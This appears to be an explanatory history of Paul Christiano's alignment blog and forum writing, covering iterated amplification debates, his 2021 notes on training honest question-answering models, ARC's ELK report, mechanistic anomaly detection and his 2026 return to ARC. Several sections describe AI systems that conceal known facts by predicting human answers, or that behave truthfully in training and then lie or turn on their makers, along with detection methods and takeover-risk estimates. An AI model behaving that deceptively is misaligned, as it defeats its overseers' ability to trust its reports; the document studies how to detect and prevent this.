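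Readers could also easily miss changes on the blog. While rereading a post from March 2016, Dai found notes that Christiano had added later. In one, Christiano wrote that by the end of 2016 the problem in the post no longer seemed the most serious, and in another he doubted whether a different part of the plan was possible. Dai took this to mean that Christiano now considered the whole approach harder, and told another researcher so on the EA Forum.

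The forums also kept old essays in front of new readers. One reader, who found the iterated amplification sequence through a beginners' guide and noticed that many of the posts were from 2018, asked, *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?* Christiano answered that it was still a plausible way to train AI systems more capable than people, but that its limits had turned out to be important. The method breaks a hard question into a tree of easier ones, and he now thought the abilities of the available models limited how large that tree could usefully be. He had discussed some of these limits before 2018, when it was unclear whether they called for small adjustments or a fundamental change.

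### Where people raised objections

Some serious criticism appeared on Medium, including part of Christiano's long argument with Dai, but the largest discussions were on LessWrong, even before the Alignment Forum opened. LessWrong's *Iterated Amplification* page lists 54 comments on Yudkowsky's critique of iterated amplification, from 19 May 2018, and 74 on the FAQ about Christiano's research agenda, from that July. In the FAQ's comments, Yudkowsky described where he thought he and Christiano disagreed, but did not want to argue at length until he knew whether Christiano endorsed the FAQ's account.

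Dai had noticed a related problem in about 2017. He wanted to test Christiano's ideas, but Christiano seemed to be the only person working on them who could answer, so Dai suggested that somebody hold a workshop. Under "Clarifying 'AI alignment'", Shah offered to explain the ideas in his own words. Dai welcomed the offer, saying he often understood Christiano better when someone else explained his ideas.

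Dai also objected to the essay itself, arguing that by using "alignment" only for an AI's motives, Christiano had classed other problems as matters of competence and implied that they mattered less. Dai thought some of these problems were crucial and urgent, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs.

Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to make some research look less important, and said he should not have written that the excluded problems were "much less urgent", though that sentence is still in the forum copy. But he kept the definition because he wanted to discuss and compare the problems separately.

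They then argued about whether an AI aligned in Christiano's sense could still corrupt people's values. Dai thought it could, for instance by giving people power faster than their morals could adapt, or by sincerely offering them a persuasive but wrong philosophical argument. Christiano wanted a positive case for thinking the risk was very large, and sketched one himself. He wrote that if human values are very sensitive to their surroundings, the changes within a single generation might destroy half the value of the future. Dai replied that they had discussed the subject before without coming close to agreement, and that it was fine to disagree.

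## Did posting stop after ARC was founded, and why?

Christiano kept posting on ai-alignment.com for about two years after he announced ARC on 26 April 2021. Posting declined, but well after ARC had opened. The latest known post, "My views on 'doom'", is from 27 April 2023.

The posts came in bursts. Christiano published at least seven between late April and July 2021. The first two were "Low-stakes alignment" and "Mundane solutions to exotic problems", and the rest were about getting AI systems to answer questions honestly. He published one more in early 2022, then at least five between 25 November and the end of that year. In the "doom" post, he clarified how likely he thought various bad outcomes were, because people kept misunderstanding or misquoting him.

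In a forum comment from about 2023, Christiano gave earlier dates, saying he had written a fair amount about alignment "from 2014-2020". But the discussion was about what researchers used to believe, so he may have chosen those years because they mattered to the argument.

### The notes of 2021

Most of the 2021 posts deal with one problem. Suppose people train an AI to watch video of the last few days and answer questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. The AI might learn to report what it believes, or it might learn to predict what a human would answer, which works equally well in training as long as the humans are right. But if somebody blackmails Alice and fools the humans, an AI that predicts human answers will conceal the blackmail even though it knows about it.

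In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* (Christiano, 2021), he tried to work out why training might favour the dishonest AI. He assumed that training tends to produce simple models, and measured simplicity by the number of bits it takes to specify one. Both AIs need the same model of the world, which might take a trillion bits. The honest one also needs rules for translating that model into ordinary language, which take perhaps 10,000 more. The dishonest one only has to find the humans in its model and copy their answers, which might take 1,000.

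His remedy was to train a single model that gives both kinds of answer. The first stage of training fills in half of the world model, leaving out how humans answer questions. The second stage fills in the rest, and keeps only versions in which the two kinds of answer agree on a set of questions that the humans reliably get right. Perhaps only one in 2^10,000 ways of modelling humans would have them use language correctly, so this condition saves 10,000 bits. The two sets of rules take 11,000 bits together, so the saving leaves 1,000 extra bits, the same as for the dishonest AI.

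Christiano thought this could at best give honest answers an equal chance. To favour them, he would add questions that an ordinary human gets wrong but that a more careful process, using cameras, several people and other AI systems, gets right.

He wrote the note much as he had written his posts from 2015. It opens with a warning that it is "very much work in progress", and he thought almost none of the details were likely to hold up. He planned next to look for cases where all his ideas so far would fail.

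The follow-up, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (Christiano, 2021), is more formal. It describes an ideal human who sees some evidence ω, works out how likely each possible history *s* of the world is, and answers a question *q* on that basis:

HumanAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | O(*s*) = ω))

Here O(*s*) is what the human would observe if *s* were the true history. If asked whether there is a cat in the room, such a person might say there was one until recently but it has probably just left. But an AI may not divide the world into the same possibilities as a human, so the formula doesn't directly determine its answer.

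### The report on latent knowledge

In December 2021, ARC published "Eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK, a long report on the same problem by Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra. Xu and Cotra had already helped with the 2021 notes, and Christiano thanked both for discussions in the first one.

The report also had a different purpose. Cold Takes' *AI alignment research links* describes much of it as a game between a "builder", who proposes ways to train an honest AI, and a "breaker", who looks for ways they could fail. Christiano had played both parts himself in the notes, but the report invited strangers to play the builder, and ARC offered cash prizes for new moves. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* calls ELK a "technical report / contest / paradigm", which would poorly describe any single post on the blog.

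The report was much longer because readers who wanted to take part needed a full statement of the problem. One forum reader complained that it spent ten times as much space on a single idea as one of Christiano's own posts and conveyed less of the overall goal of the research. The reader also found it less in Christiano's "native language".

The report didn't replace the blog, though. Christiano wrote about ELK there in early 2022, a couple of months after the report came out.

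### The notes of late 2022

In his question-and-answer session at the end of April 2021, Christiano guessed that he would start one or two new blogs in the next five years. He said a lot depended on whether ARC would start a separate blog or take over ai-alignment.com. ARC started its own blog, and for a while he posted on both.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Christiano, 2022) appeared on ai-alignment.com, the Alignment Forum and ARC's blog. In the ARC version, Christiano called it an informal description of joint work with Xu and "not a polished product intended to be understandable to many people". It was still a working note, but it now described ARC's work.

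The note's example is a diamond in a vault. An AI predicts what the security cameras will show, and its owner wants to know whether the diamond will really be there or whether somebody will tamper with the cameras. Christiano proposed looking inside the AI for an explanation of why it predicted a safe diamond during training. For each new prediction, the system would check whether some part of that explanation accounts for nearly all the training cases but not the new one. If so, the AI may be predicting a safe diamond for an unusual reason, and the system would flag the prediction.

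In the comments, Christiano applied this to deception. Suppose an AI decides each time whether to tell the truth or turn on its makers, and in training always chooses to tell the truth. An explanation that replaces this decision with a fixed "tell the truth" still fits all the training data. But it fails the first time the AI decides to lie, so the system would flag the lie.

One commenter, Vaniver, thought the method would struggle with anything new, since a new cancer drug can't cure a patient "for the normal reason". Christiano replied that the patient only has to appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy. He was more confident that he had chosen the right problem than that his strategy for such cases would work. Another commenter, Ramana Kumar, suspected that the AI's idea of a diamond staying put might differ subtly from a human's, so the usual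 explanation could still hold after a theft. Christiano thought this was probably impossible, but admitted nobody could settle it without a clearer definition of an explanation.

He also used the comments to try out another question he had first posted on Facebook. A simple test for prime numbers checks whether *x*ⁿ and *x* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers, for a different reason. Mathematicians have an efficient way to tell the two apart. Christiano asked whether this was luck or whether such a method always exists, and invited counterexamples. He returned to the question that December in a blog post, "Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?"

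Christiano compared the note with the ELK report. He wrote that he and his colleagues had first tried simple options that avoided philosophical problems and complicated new machinery. They had now "given up on the easy outs" and were trying to define formally what it means for something to happen for the typical reason.

### Why did he post less?

Christiano doesn't seem to have explained why he stopped using the blog. He did explain why he left OpenAI, but he wanted to do more theoretical work, which would suggest more posts. He would probably have left sooner if a colleague's departure hadn't put him in charge of the alignment team. Many of the people he used to talk to at OpenAI had also left.

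In the same session, Christiano mentioned a "big gap" between what he had written up and what he wanted to write up. He wanted to cover, among other things, whose values an AI should be aligned with, and why he thought researchers should keep that question separate from the technical methods. He also said his favourite post was probably an early one, on approval-directed agents.

Work with colleagues is one likely reason. Besides the ELK report, Christiano wrote "Formalizing the presumption of independence" with Xu and Eric Neyman. The paper is about how mathematicians reason when they have good grounds for believing something but no proof. Xu could also explain the work, and Filan interviewed him about the paper and mechanistic anomaly detection in July 2023. But this didn't end the blog by itself, since the late 2022 posts came from the same collaboration.

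Running ARC must also have taken time. In 2021 Christiano hoped to hire about two researchers that year and then double ARC's size every year or two. He said he was "very ignorant" about fundraising, payroll, office leases and dealing with the tax authorities, and expected to learn a lot about them. ARC also came to house a separate group that tested AI models and later became METR. But there is no record of how Christiano divided his time, and the blog was busiest in ARC's first few months, when he was still setting it up.

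By then he could also reach readers without the blog. His most popular forum post, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", is a reply to Yudkowsky that he wrote directly for the forums in June 2022. It had 917 points when Longterm Wiki saved a copy of his profile in March 2026. "Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research", which he wrote for the forums in January 2023, had 254. "AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications", which he had posted on both the forums and the blog six weeks earlier, had 255. Posting on the blog too doesn't seem to have reduced his readership, and may not have increased it much.

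Christiano might have posted new essays on the forums instead of the blog, but he went quiet there too. The first post listed on his saved profile is "Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation", from October 2023, so he had apparently published no new forum post for more than two years. He may have thought he had better uses for his time. In 2021 he suggested that researchers should spend 5–10% of their time on public communication, and that private conversations with other researchers were "way more valuable". He also liked the idea of eventually hiring people at ARC whose main job would be to explain the research.

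Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024, a year after his last known blog post and about six months after his last forum post, so the job can't explain why he stopped. It probably limited what he could say in public, or at least how much time he had to say it, which could well explain why he stayed quiet.

Christiano therefore probably stopped posting because joint work and the forums had made the blog less necessary by 2023 and ARC took up more of his time as it grew. The government job then probably kept him from starting again. This is an inference from the dates, and it could be wrong about how much each reason mattered.

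### The return to ARC

On 4 August 2026, Christiano announced on the Alignment Forum that he had returned to ARC as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he said he would spend most of the next six months on its research. He was still working in government one day a week, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute.

ARC's aims in 2026 have a lot in common with those in the November 2022 note. Its researchers want to explain how a neural network produces its behaviour in training, use the explanation to predict what it will do elsewhere, and then train it to behave better. Christiano described this as two bets. One is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which he thought very likely. The other is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which he thought had a less than 50% chance of being true.

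Christiano thought there was a 20–30% chance that existing methods would break down before AI became broadly superhuman, and about a 10% chance that ARC would reach its most ambitious goals in time. He estimated that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. Though that change is small, he thought very few other projects could compete with it. He also thought that if the approach was going to fail, ARC had a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

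The forum soon served the same purpose for him as before. A commenter objected that existing methods could hardly "break down" later, since they were already failing to align current models. Christiano replied that he meant specifically that people would no longer be able to use those methods to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over.

Christiano wrote that he had a lot to say about why ARC might succeed and planned to write more over the coming months. It is unclear how much of this he has published. As of November 2026, recent posts on ARC's blog mostly described work by teams. One announced a public contest to improve ARC's methods for predicting the output of neural networks with random weights, and another named Christiano as one of five collaborators. Colleagues now also write some of the general explanations. For example, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*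 lists the plan's ingredients and marks mechanistic anomaly detection as optional. There is no sign of a new post on ai-alignment.com.
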